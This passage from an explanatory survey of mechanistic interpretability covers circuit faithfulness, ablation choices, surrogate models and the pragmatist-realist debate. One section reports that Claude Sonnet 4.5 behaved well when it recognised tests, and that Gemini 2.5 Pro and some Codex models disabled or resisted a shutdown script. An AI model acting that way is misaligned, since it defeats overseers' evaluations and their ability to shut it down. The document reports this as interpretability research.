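Some circuits gave more correct answers than the full network under noise. This makes them better at computing XOR, but not better explanations of the network, because an explanation should reproduce the network's mistakes.

### Interventions on the same circuits

The author then set neurons to new values in the network trained with noise. If a neuron belonged to the circuit, the author changed it in both the circuit and the network and compared the effects. If it was outside the circuit, the author changed it only in the network, where the change should have no effect if the circuit is complete.

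| Neuron changed | New value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the circuit | Normal | Circuit 34 matched slightly better than 44 |
| Inside the circuit | Extreme | Most circuits passed |
| Outside the circuit | Normal | Both leading circuits passed |
| Outside the circuit | Extreme | Every circuit failed |

Circuit 34 had the slightly better average. The extreme values were the least informative. Neurons of the type used here level off at high and low inputs, which probably explains why so many circuits passed the second test. The fourth test may also be too strict, because setting any neuron with some connection to the output to a large enough value can disturb the output.

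A fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, separated the two circuits more clearly. It treated each whole circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its environment, then swapped them between runs on different inputs. Several circuits scored perfectly on both tests of the circuit itself, which measured whether restoring it brings back the original output and whether disturbing it destroys that output. Circuit 34 alone scored best on both tests of the environment, which measured whether the rest of the network could restore the output by itself and whether disturbing the rest would destroy it.

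So interventions identified a best set of neurons where ordinary inputs had not. But the different selections of connections among those neurons still all had the same scores. The author suggests studying the network's weights next, since these tests change only its activity.

The known ground truth that the author describes is the function, not the mechanism. The weights came from training, so nobody knew in advance which circuit was right, unlike in the hand-built networks described earlier. Circuit 34 is the most self-contained candidate by these measures, but if the network has two working pathways, it could still leave one out.

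### How much a four-input task can tell us

When a researcher finds two good circuits in a language model, a more thorough search might find a third that is better than both. Méloux and colleagues ruled this out for their XOR network by listing every possible circuit, and 85 circuits still tied for best.

However, the task is unusually easy to pass because it has only four input combinations. A function of ten Boolean inputs has 1,024, so a circuit that matched its network by coincidence on four of them would probably fail on others. Some of the 85 circuits may have passed only because the test was so short. Méloux and colleagues discuss the limits of toy models, and their counts fell when a network learned more functions, which suggests that harder tests do eliminate candidates.

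One could make the test harder without changing the task, by requiring agreement on a continuous range of inputs. Hadad and colleagues do this with a program that can prove facts about neural networks. They connect the circuit and the full network to the same input, and ask the program whether any input within a distance ε of a chosen one makes

|circuit's output − network's output| > δ

If the program proves that no counterexample exists, the circuit is within δ of the network everywhere in the region checked, including at the infinitely many points that nobody tested. In experiments on image classifiers, circuits found by the usual sampling methods could stop agreeing with the network after even tiny changes to the input.

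Applied to the XOR networks, this would probably shorten the list of 85, but it would favour the circuits that best copy the network's behaviour between the corners. In a network trained only at the corners, that behaviour is largely accidental. It also can't separate circuits whose outputs are the same throughout the region. The invented network with duplicate neurons p and r has two such circuits, one with p and one with r, which give identical outputs for every pair of input numbers.

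## Measurements on language models

Nobody knows the true mechanism of a trained language model, and it has far too many possible circuits to list. Researchers therefore can't check an explanation against the right one, as they can in a hand-built network, or count the alternatives, as they can for XOR. This is why the earlier results on transcoders of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 were only indirect. Researchers can still compare explanations with one another, and test whether models that give the same answers are similar in any other way.

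### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Companies keep the weights of many leading models secret. Outsiders can send prompts and, at best, see the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Many researchers therefore study an open model and hope their findings also apply to the closed ones. The open model serves as a surrogate, although nobody extracted it from its target.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how well this works for eleven models from four families (Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini). Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question and model, they calculated

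log-odds = log(probability of "yes") − log(probability of "no")

which is positive if the model favours "yes" and grows with its confidence. They then deleted one sentence from the prompt and recorded how much the log-odds changed. If a deletion lowers the log-odds from 3 to 1, for example, the sentence contributed 2 towards "yes".

The measure of agreement between two models was the squared correlation, r², which is 1 if a straight-line formula exactly converts one model's numbers into the other's. The table gives the median over pairs of models. The last three rows cover only open models because those measurements require access to a model's internals.

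| What the researchers compared | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | 0.718 |
| Effect of deleting a sentence | 0.451 |
| Effect of deleting a word | 0.168 |
| Attention paid to each part of the prompt | 0.904 |
| How far deleting a sentence moves the internal state | 0.843 |
| How closely that movement lines up with the "yes"–"no" direction | 0.201 |

Repeated measurements agreed with each other at 0.913 or better, so noise doesn't explain the low score for sentences. Predictions agreed more than deletion effects did in 360 of 385 comparisons across seven test settings.

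Examining the models' internals was not necessarily more informative than examining their outputs. The open models attended to the same parts of the prompt, and deleting a sentence changed their internal states by similar amounts. But the models differed in how far this change favoured one answer, which largely determines the effect on the output. One model's attention to a sentence was almost uncorrelated with how much another model's answer depended on that sentence (r² of about 0.002).

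The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 is partly a statistical effect. The questions fall into two groups, those with the answer "yes" and those with the answer "no". If both models usually answer correctly, their log-odds are high in one group and low in the other, so the two models' log-odds correlate well even if their confidence within each group is unrelated. A deletion effect compares two log-odds for the same question, so the difference between groups cancels out.

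When Chlenski and colleagues looked at the "yes" and "no" clusters separately, the gap nearly disappeared. Agreement was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for deletions on "yes" questions, and 0.407 and 0.429 on "no" questions. On questions that both models got right, agreement was much higher for deletions than for predictions (0.559 against 0.214 for "yes"), although limiting the comparison to right answers also narrows the range of log-odds. The conference abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* omits these results and says that agreement on predictions "substantially overstates" agreement on behaviour. The fuller results support the narrower conclusion that much of the overall agreement on predictions came from both models finding the right answer, which two models can do for different reasons.

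Closer copies agreed more, and two versions of Llama with 70 billion weights had the highest agreement of any pair on both predictions (0.956) and deleted sentences (0.826). In a case study, researchers used an open Qwen model to guess which sentence mattered most to GPT-4o. Qwen was right 82% of the time on the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported its own answer, and 47% of the time on the rest. On the first group, random guessing would have been right 29% of the time and counting shared words 63%. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help show when to trust its guess.

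### How researchers remove the rest of the model

Researchers test a circuit by removing everything outside it, which they can do in several ways. *Zero ablation* sets a component's output to zero, *mean ablation* replaces the output with its average over many prompts, and *resample ablation* replaces it with the output from another prompt. Zero ablation removes everything the component contributes, while the other two methods preserve whatever stays the same across the prompts.

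Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much this choice matters for the best-known circuit in a language model. GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name, "Mary". The usual score for the circuit is

recovery = (circuit's preference for the right name over the wrong one) ÷ (full model's preference)

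The circuit's discoverers had reported 87%, using mean ablation of whole components. When Miller and colleagues removed individual connections instead, the median rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than GPT-2 did. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when components were removed at every position in the sentence than when they were removed only where the circuit's description excluded them. Scores also varied between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average could be good even if the circuit and the model differed on many prompts.

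They found the reason by studying a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection gives an attention head the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with one from another input (resample ablation) therefore changes nothing, so a search that uses this method leaves the connection out. Setting the value to zero (zero ablation) removes the position information, so a search that uses zero ablation keeps the connection. Earlier researchers had tested three resampling-based search methods against the zero-ablation circuit and found them imperfect, but all three were perfect when tested against the circuit that resampling requires.

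A circuit's score therefore depends partly on the removal method, which determines what the circuit must do. GPT-2's circuit must include whatever makes the model produce a name at all if the removed parts' outputs are set to zero, but it only has to choose between the names if those outputs are replaced with averages over similar sentences.

Two studies from 2026 found large effects of the same kind. In one, an automatic search for GPT-2's name circuit kept 353 connections on average with resample ablation and 2,195 with zero ablation. The other, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found that two ways of disabling the same neurons gave opposite answers about whether they mattered. Its author asked a small Qwen model ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons that seemed important. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right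 option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons also mattered for rephrased and new questions. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions made no difference.

The neurons' values were about 2.5 in size and typically varied by only 0.12 between questions. The model depended on this nearly constant signal, but there was no sign that it contained information about any particular capital. Someone who only set the neurons to zero and compared the result with a random comparison group could easily have concluded that these neurons store the capital of France.

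### Circuits on new kinds of prompt

Researchers describe GPT-2's name circuit as an algorithm that finds the names, discards any that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on prompts where this algorithm can't work. For instance, if a prompt names Mary once and another person twice, adding "Mary was happy" to the middle makes both names appear twice.

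| How often the right name appears | Model's preference for it | Circuit's preference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once (original prompts) | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit failed as a surrogate because it did the task better than the model it was meant to represent. Measuring its accuracy on the task would not have revealed this, since it output the right name almost every time.

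The test favored the circuit because its prompts repeated both "John" and "Mary". Certain attention heads in GPT-2 detect repeated names, and the circuit connects them to the second "John" but not to a second "Mary", because the original prompts had no second "Mary". With everything outside the circuit removed, these heads could detect only that "John" was a repeat, so the circuit suppressed "John" and output "Mary". The full model detects both repeats, so its output favors "Mary" less strongly.

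Nainani and colleagues then extracted new circuits from the new prompts. These circuits used all 26 components of the original and added some connections. The circuit for the second row of the table added 10 and had a ratio of 0.765, and the circuit for the third row added 20 and had a ratio of 0.778. The original circuit's components had generalised well, but its connections depended on the prompts used to find them.

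Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a later study, from 2026, which found that circuits for single prompts fell into families by sentence template and that the same head carried different signals in different templates. Circuits that use the same components therefore may not perform the same computation.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied the opposite possibility, that circuits with different connections do the same computation. They kept the task fixed and varied only how common the tokens were. The model reads five tokens, then a target token, then ten distracting tokens, then the first five again, and has to output the target. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and from a control mixture. They ran three circuit searches for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, which had from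 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and obtained 75 circuits.

The search method, ACDC, tests the model's connections one at a time. It swaps each connection's value for its value on a corrupted prompt, in which random tokens replace the repeated ones. If this barely changes the model's output probabilities, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. In the largest model, the circuits kept about 2.8% of the connections.

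The table shows the overlap between pairs of circuits, measured as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The last two columns show the accuracy gain, in percentage points, from adding the connections specific to one band to a core selected under all five conditions.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
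|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

In the largest model, the circuits extracted for rare words and for common words differed in most of their connections, but two circuits extracted using words from the same frequency band differed nearly as much. This difference alone therefore doesn't show that the model handles rare and common words differently. The connections that looked specific to one band also helped almost equally on the others. In every model above 70 million weights, the connections selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strict core lacked.

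The circuits could not fully replace each other. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits from more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rarer-word circuits being larger. When they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement, band-specific connections again helped on all the bands, but this asymmetry did not recur.

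### Why the level of evaluation matters

Many earlier studies used a looser test, which kept all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit contained any of them, even those the search had deleted. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this *source-level* evaluation and compare it with *edge-level* evaluation, which keeps only the selected connections.

The strict core had an accuracy of 51% to 99% at source level but only 12% to 62% at edge level. In the largest model, the difference was 85 percentage points. The edge-level test shows that the core is far from enough, and that different sets of additional connections can complete it about equally well. The source-level test alone would make the core look like nearly the whole mechanism.

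A finer test can give a higher score. On GPT-2's name circuit, Miller and colleagues got higher scores by removing connections than by removing whole components. They recommend testing a circuit at the level of detail used to describe it, so a circuit described as a list of connections needs a test that removes connections.

### One mechanism or several

Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that each search samples from a large set of interchangeable circuits. If so, the differences between two circuits come mainly from the search, and the model uses the same mechanism to copy rare and common words.

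To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token. The models had to either copy the answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. Disabling groups of components confirmed that six of these models used different parts for the two rules. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for the same rule, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models trained to have them.

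The evidence that Pythia uses a single mechanism is weaker than the evidence that its circuits are interchangeable. Measuring how well one circuit replaces another compares only outputs, so it has the same weakness as any other fidelity score. The researchers also swapped internal states between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time, as often as when both prompts came from the same band. These swaps didn't need the kind of flexible alignment map that fitted even random Pythia models. But they worked best near the end of the network, for example at layer 21 of 24, where the model may already have found the answer. They may therefore show only that the model stores its answer in the same form for all words, not that it finds the answer in the same way.

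The contents of the core are better evidence. Earlier research had found that language models copy sequences with two types of attention head. One attends to the previous token, and the other finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copies what came next. In the largest model, the core included all 25 heads that had the second type's attention pattern.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that could choose the right name with everything else set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and were both 100% accurate, but they shared only 96 connections. In 20 searches of this kind, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit and only 11 appeared in all of them. They conclude that a task need not have one privileged circuit,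 or even a common core.

Part of the conflict with the Pythia results comes from how the two groups counted. A connection had to appear in all 20 of the GPT-2 circuits to count as shared, but in only three of five Pythia conditions to belong to the larger core. The test for the GPT-2 circuits was also easier, since they only had to rank the right name above one other. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared this requirement with a stricter one, that circuits match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next token. The lowest overlap between circuits was 0.064 under the easier requirement and 0.340 under the stricter one. As in the Boolean networks, the stricter requirement allowed less variation among circuits.

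### Redundancy and self-repair

Circuits can differ so much because language models often have several ways to produce the same output. When two parts are interchangeable, like the duplicate neurons in the invented XOR network, a search can delete either one but must then keep the other, so the search order determines which one ends up in the circuit. Chen and colleagues got substantially different circuits just by changing the order in which ACDC examined the heads within each layer.

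A network can also compensate for damage while it runs, which researchers call *self-repair*. GPT-2 has backup heads that contribute little to the name task until someone disables the main heads, and then do much of what those heads did. Deleting a main head therefore makes it look less important than it was. A circuit that leaves out the backups can match the model closely in ordinary use but wrongly predict that disabling the main heads would destroy the behaviour.

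Chen and colleagues found compensation in a chain of three connections, which run from the input to the first perceptron block, from there to a late attention head, and from the head to the output. On its own, this chain chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Cutting any one connection left the full model's accuracy at 99.8% or more, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. A researcher who tested the connections one at a time would have judged all three unnecessary.

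They don't think self-repair explains their nearly separate circuits, because they take both to be active in ordinary use, whereas backups are mostly idle. Their own figures give some reason to doubt this. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, along with the rest of the model, but accuracy falls to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to the second circuit, or it works only when other parts of the model aren't interfering. A circuit's ability to do a task alone, with everything else set to zero, is therefore not good evidence that it does the task by itself in ordinary use.

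### Every subset of twelve neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tests all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons, using questions that take two steps to answer. One asks who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate step is to identify the main character, Simba, and the answer is Scar.

The test used questions that the model normally got right. For each question, the author chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they had when the model answered only the first step. If the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", the author counted the answer as flipped.

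| Model | Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flipped an answer | Flipped answers with two non-overlapping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Changing twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. Changing the chosen neurons had similar effects on rephrased versions of the question, but much weaker effects on other questions. Copying in values from an unrelated two-step question also greatly weakened the model's preference for the right answer, so part of the effect came from disruption rather than from the idea of Simba.

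In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group flipped the answer, two non-overlapping subsets could each flip it too. A researcher who found only one of these subsets might have reported it as the place where the model stores the intermediate step.

Alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. The author measured confidence by the *margin*, the difference between the model's scores for the right answer and the intermediate one. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 answers with a margin below 4, but for 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. The pattern needs a new test because the author chose this cut-off after seeing the Qwen results, and the margins varied with the model and the question.

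Simple arithmetic could produce such a pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5 and their effects add up, as they roughly did in the experiment. If the margin is 2.6, any six neurons are enough to flip the answer, so the 12 can be split into two sets that each flip it alone. If the margin is 3.4, it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap. The neurons have the same effects in both cases, but only the less confident answer seems to have two separate explanations.

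Even for the confident answers, the test can't rule out that another set of neurons elsewhere in the model would also flip them. It covered only 12 neurons, which the author picked mainly for their strong individual effects, and changed them only at the last token of the prompt.

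## Whether a surrogate must match the mechanism at all

A researcher who finds two circuits that explain the same answer equally well can look for evidence to choose between them or decide the choice doesn't matter. *Pragmatists* judge a surrogate by what people can do with it, while *realists* want it to describe the steps the network takes.

### The case for usefulness

The pragmatic view comes from an older debate about science. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that a good theory only has to be *empirically adequate*, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is true, including those nobody has observed yet. Its claims about things nobody can observe, such as electrons, don't have to be true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites him in support of treating explanations of networks as models that help people predict and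 control them.

Physics has a famous pair of accounts that nobody needs to rank. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at position x and with velocity v. In Lagrangian mechanics, a physicist writes down

L = ½mv² − ½kx²

and applies a general rule, that the rate of change of ∂L/∂v equals ∂L/∂x. The result is mass × acceleration = −kx. In Hamiltonian mechanics, the physicist replaces velocity with momentum, p = mv, and writes down

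H = p²/2m + ½kx²

Two other general rules then give the rate of change of x as p/m and the rate of change of p as −kx. Combining these two equations gives mass × acceleration = −kx again. One account has one equation, for position, and the other has two, for position and momentum, but they predict the same motion from any starting point. Physicists use whichever makes a problem easier.

Some rival explanations of a network are equivalent in this way. Four of the eight readings of the invented XOR circuit, for example, were the same account with "on" and "off" swapped. But the two XOR formulas can predict different outputs when someone forces an intermediate value in the network. Both versions of mechanics predict the same new motion when someone hits the weight on the spring, because p = mv translates any state of one into a state of the other. A pragmatist can therefore leave two surrogates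 unranked only if they give the same predictions for everything people intend to do with the network.

Van Fraassen's standard is also stricter for networks than it first appears. Researchers can record every number inside a network, which makes its internal values observable, unlike electrons, on his view. So a surrogate that gets only the outputs right wouldn't be empirically adequate.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

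In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now judges methods by how well they do on a *proxy task*, a measurable task that stands in for a real safety goal.

Its main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in its internal state associated with recognising a test, and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. They did this without a full account of how the model recognises tests. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break an internal state into a few readable parts, did no better than this simple subtraction.

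The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It got them to reproduce internal states more closely, but couldn't work out what a smaller error would allow anyone to do. It learned more from testing the prediction that probes built from their readable parts would cope better with unfamiliar inputs. The probes mostly didn't. The team thinks similar lessons apply to transcoders.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also gives a reason to doubt that a complete mechanism would be very useful. The team suspects that networks combine some clear structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. A surrogate that included all of them might be as hard to understand as the network. The team grants that it may just be giving up, but it doesn't think that making AI safe requires near-complete reverse engineering.

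A useful result can still depend on a claim about mechanism, as it does in the audit. The 8% figure is evidence of hidden misbehaviour only if the subtracted direction affected the model's recognition of tests and not much else. If that direction also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour the researchers measured. The DeepMind team doesn't believe this happened, but says researchers need to check for it. They would need to know what that one direction does to check this, but wouldn't need a map of the whole network.

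In a second example, researchers correctly predicted the effect of an intervention without looking inside the network. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through maths problems in a test, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. But another research group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation that worked for Gemini didn't cover them.

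### The case for the real steps

Realists hold that the network takes particular steps whether or not anyone discovers them, and that a surrogate with different steps is wrong even if it is useful. The practical argument for this view is that people can only test the conditions they think of. Suppose a network adds three-digit numbers correctly. It has a good chance of adding seven-digit numbers too if it adds digit by digit and carries, but no chance if it has memorised the sums. Someone who has seen only its answers to three-digit problems can't tell which method it uses.

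In their work on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues describe suggestive evidence that networks begin to generalise as step-by-step methods replace memorised answers in their hidden layers.

The evidence supports a limited version of realism. Knowing the steps a network follows helps predict its behavior in new conditions if it still follows them there. A network that carries digits correctly could fail on seven-digit numbers if it can't keep track of that many positions, so a forecast based on its steps still needs testing.

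### A machine that stores every conversation

The best-known argument that behaviour isn't enough is about intelligence. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could pass such a test without thinking.

The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines programmers who list every one in which the second speaker's half makes sense. The machine then works as follows:

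1. The judge types a sentence.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence.
3. The judge replies, and the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with those three sentences.
4. It picks one of these, types its fourth sentence, and continues in the same way.

Block describes a machine that would respond sensibly to anything a judge typed, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

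He rules out some processes but accepts many different ones, and they don't have to resemble ours. He also imagines Martians who write papers and make films as we do, but whose minds turn out to work very differently, and says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent.

The obvious objection to Block's machine is that it could never exist. Block starts with an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. That allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of 100 sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Storing them as a branching tree, with one reply to each of the judge's 50 remarks, would only reduce this to about 10⁷⁵⁰. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a definition of intelligence.

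Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that passing the test can't logically prove intelligence, but thinks it can come extremely close. A machine that answers from a stored table needs the table to double in size for each extra bit of information the judge might type. Shieber estimated that even a table the size of the universe could cover less than a minute of conversation. A machine that passes a longer test on unpredictable questions is therefore almost certainly not looking up its answers. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the lookup machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

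Shieber's argument applies to networks too. If a network correctly answers far more questions than it has room to store answers for, its outputs alone are evidence that it isn't a lookup table. As with Moore's machines, a limit on size makes behaviour more informative. But the argument can't distinguish one compact method from another, just as a conversation couldn't distinguish Block's humans from his Martians.

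Block's machine gives realists less support on prediction. It responds sensibly to whatever the judge types, so seeing its tapes would not help anyone predict whether its next reply during the hour-long test would make sense. Knowing what is on the tapes would help someone predict the effects of changing the machine. Erasing one stored conversation would affect only that conversation, whereas a person who forgot a common word would have trouble in thousands of conversations.

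### A dispute over the transcoder's shortcut

A similar disagreement arose over the finding that a cross-layer transcoder had replaced a two-step calculation with a one-step lookup. One reader wanted to see inputs other than 1 and −1 on which the surrogate gave the wrong output, and cared about unfaithfulness only where it led to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. One of the study's authors liked the idea but replied that two circuits could agree even on unfamiliar inputs while working differently. For example, one might multiply by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

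The toy network from that study can be used to check the author's point. It computed (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) by first finding e, f, g and h, then combining them into i. The following formula computes i in one step:

i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

The one-step formula matches the network for every combination of inputs between −1 and 1, not just for the 16 true-or-false ones. For example, when a = 1, b = −0.6, c = −0.9 and d = 0.8, the network computes e = 0.6, f = 0, g = 0 and h = 0.7, and then i = 0.6 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.3. In the formula, the second term gives 1 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.8 − 3 = 0.3 and the others give 0.

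The transcoder in the study may have learned different weights, in which case the reader's test could have exposed it. But a surrogate built from this formula would pass that test anywhere in the range even though its steps are wrong. Forcing e to 0 would reveal the error, as before. Without intervening, one would have to test inputs well outside the range to find a difference. For example, if a is 5 and the other inputs are 0, the network gives 3 and the formula gives 4.

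The reader and the author disagree about which questions an explanation has to answer. The reader wants to know what the network will output, and the author also wants to know which internal values depend on which. They agree on all the facts above, and the reader declined to argue over the definition of faithfulness.

This difference mostly disappears for anyone who plans to edit or retrain the network, because they need to know the dependencies to predict the result. For example, the school method of multiplication relies on memorised products. If an edit damaged the entry for 7 × 8, a network using this method would get 47 × 68 wrong, while one using repeated addition would not. The disagreement is harder to resolve if nobody will ever change the network. The reader then loses nothing by ignoring the dependencies, and the author wants them out of curiosity about how the network solves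 the task, or because they doubt that anyone has tested enough unfamiliar inputs.

### Testing whether two networks work the same way

Researchers can also ask whether two explanations are equivalent, rather than look for one correct explanation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian accounts of the spring would pass this kind of test, because any system that obeys one obeys the other.

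Their method compares two networks without requiring a description of how either one works. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, so each variant should work in the same way as its original. Then they check whether a network's internal states are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If q is the share of comparisons in which its own variant is closer, the score is

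congruity = 1 − |2q − 1|

If two networks work the same way, each should be hard to tell apart from the other's variants, so q is about 0.5 and congruity is about 1. If a network's own variant is always closer, congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six methods by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs were of little use in telling the methods apart. Networks that used the same method had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting methods but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected partial similarity.

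They then tested language models on completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and Pythia models share another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two mixed pairs scored higher than expected, for unclear reasons. If a large model and a small one are equivalent on some task, a researcher could study the small one instead.

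This helps us choose between equally good descriptions, but we still need other evidence. Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that other researchers had found to know which parts of a language model they could safely alter, and such circuits can change with the search method. Comparing internal states would also probably miss the transcoder's shortcut, because the transcoder reproduced every intermediate value.

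### Knowing the network without knowing the world

Scientists often train a network on data about a disease or a physical system, then explain the network in the hope of learning about the disease or system. Oh and Jin argue that accurate predictions and a faithful explanation of the network can't justify conclusions about the disease or system, however good both are. Testing the predictions compares the network's outputs with events in the world, and testing the explanation compares it with the network, so neither test compares the network's steps with those of the disease or system.

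The first of their three cases is a real one, in which networks learned to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The explanations correctly showed that the networks relied partly on markers that radiographers place on the image to show left and right. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the markers happened to predict the diagnosis. The networks lost about half of their performance on images from new hospitals.

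In the second case, the misleading feature predicts the diagnosis everywhere anyone can test. Suppose sick patients always lie in one position and healthy patients in another. A network that uses position and one that uses signs of disease would make identical predictions, and testing them on images from more hospitals wouldn't reveal the difference. An image of a sick patient in the healthy patients' position would reveal it, but somebody would have to suspect the problem and arrange to take one.

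The third network predicts correctly for every possible patient and uses no misleading feature, but it could still reach its answers by steps unlike those of the disease. A scientist who inferred the disease's mechanism from this network would be right only by luck, because another network with different steps would make the same perfect predictions and could have an equally faithful explanation.

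This is the XOR problem again, with the disease in place of the target network and the network in place of the surrogate. It is harder to solve here because a researcher can set any value inside a network but can rarely do the same inside a patient. Oh and Jin still think explanations can be a source of hypotheses, if scientists have independent grounds for taking them seriously, such as established theory or experiments on the disease itself. Building known causes into the network beforehand doesn't answer the argument, because the scientists would then only be recovering what they had put in.

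### Matching the test to the purpose

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts parts of both views. Researchers can choose the purpose of an explanation, but whether a surrogate serves that purpose is a matter of fact. A realist needs evidence that singles out one algorithm, while a pragmatist has to show that a method's success on a task would not also occur with a random network.

Rare harmful behaviour is hard to detect with a surrogate, whether or not the surrogate matches the network's mechanism. Even a readable surrogate that is right about the main steps may leave out the messy rules of thumb that cause such behaviour. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the "robust guarantees" that some people want. Tests for rare harmful behaviour therefore have to include the network itself,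 and the surrogate can help testers decide where to look.

| Purpose | Test needed | Must the surrogate's steps match? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting outputs on familiar inputs | Fidelity on a fresh random sample, with the surrogate fixed beforehand | No |
| Forecasting outputs in new conditions | Fidelity on inputs from those conditions, including some on which likely shortcuts would fail | Not if researchers can sample the conditions; otherwise the forecast depends on the steps |
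| Editing the network | The same change in both models, with a comparison of the intended effect and any side effects | Yes, for every part that the edit affects |
| Ruling out rare harmful behaviour | A proof or complete search of the network over a stated set of inputs; to limit the rate to r with 95% confidence, about 3/r random inputs without a failure | Matching steps can guide the search but can't replace it |
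| Claiming to know the algorithm | Interventions on every intermediate value, with limits on the alignment map set in advance, and the same tests on rival algorithms and a random network | Yes, apart from differences that researchers agree to ignore, such as labels |
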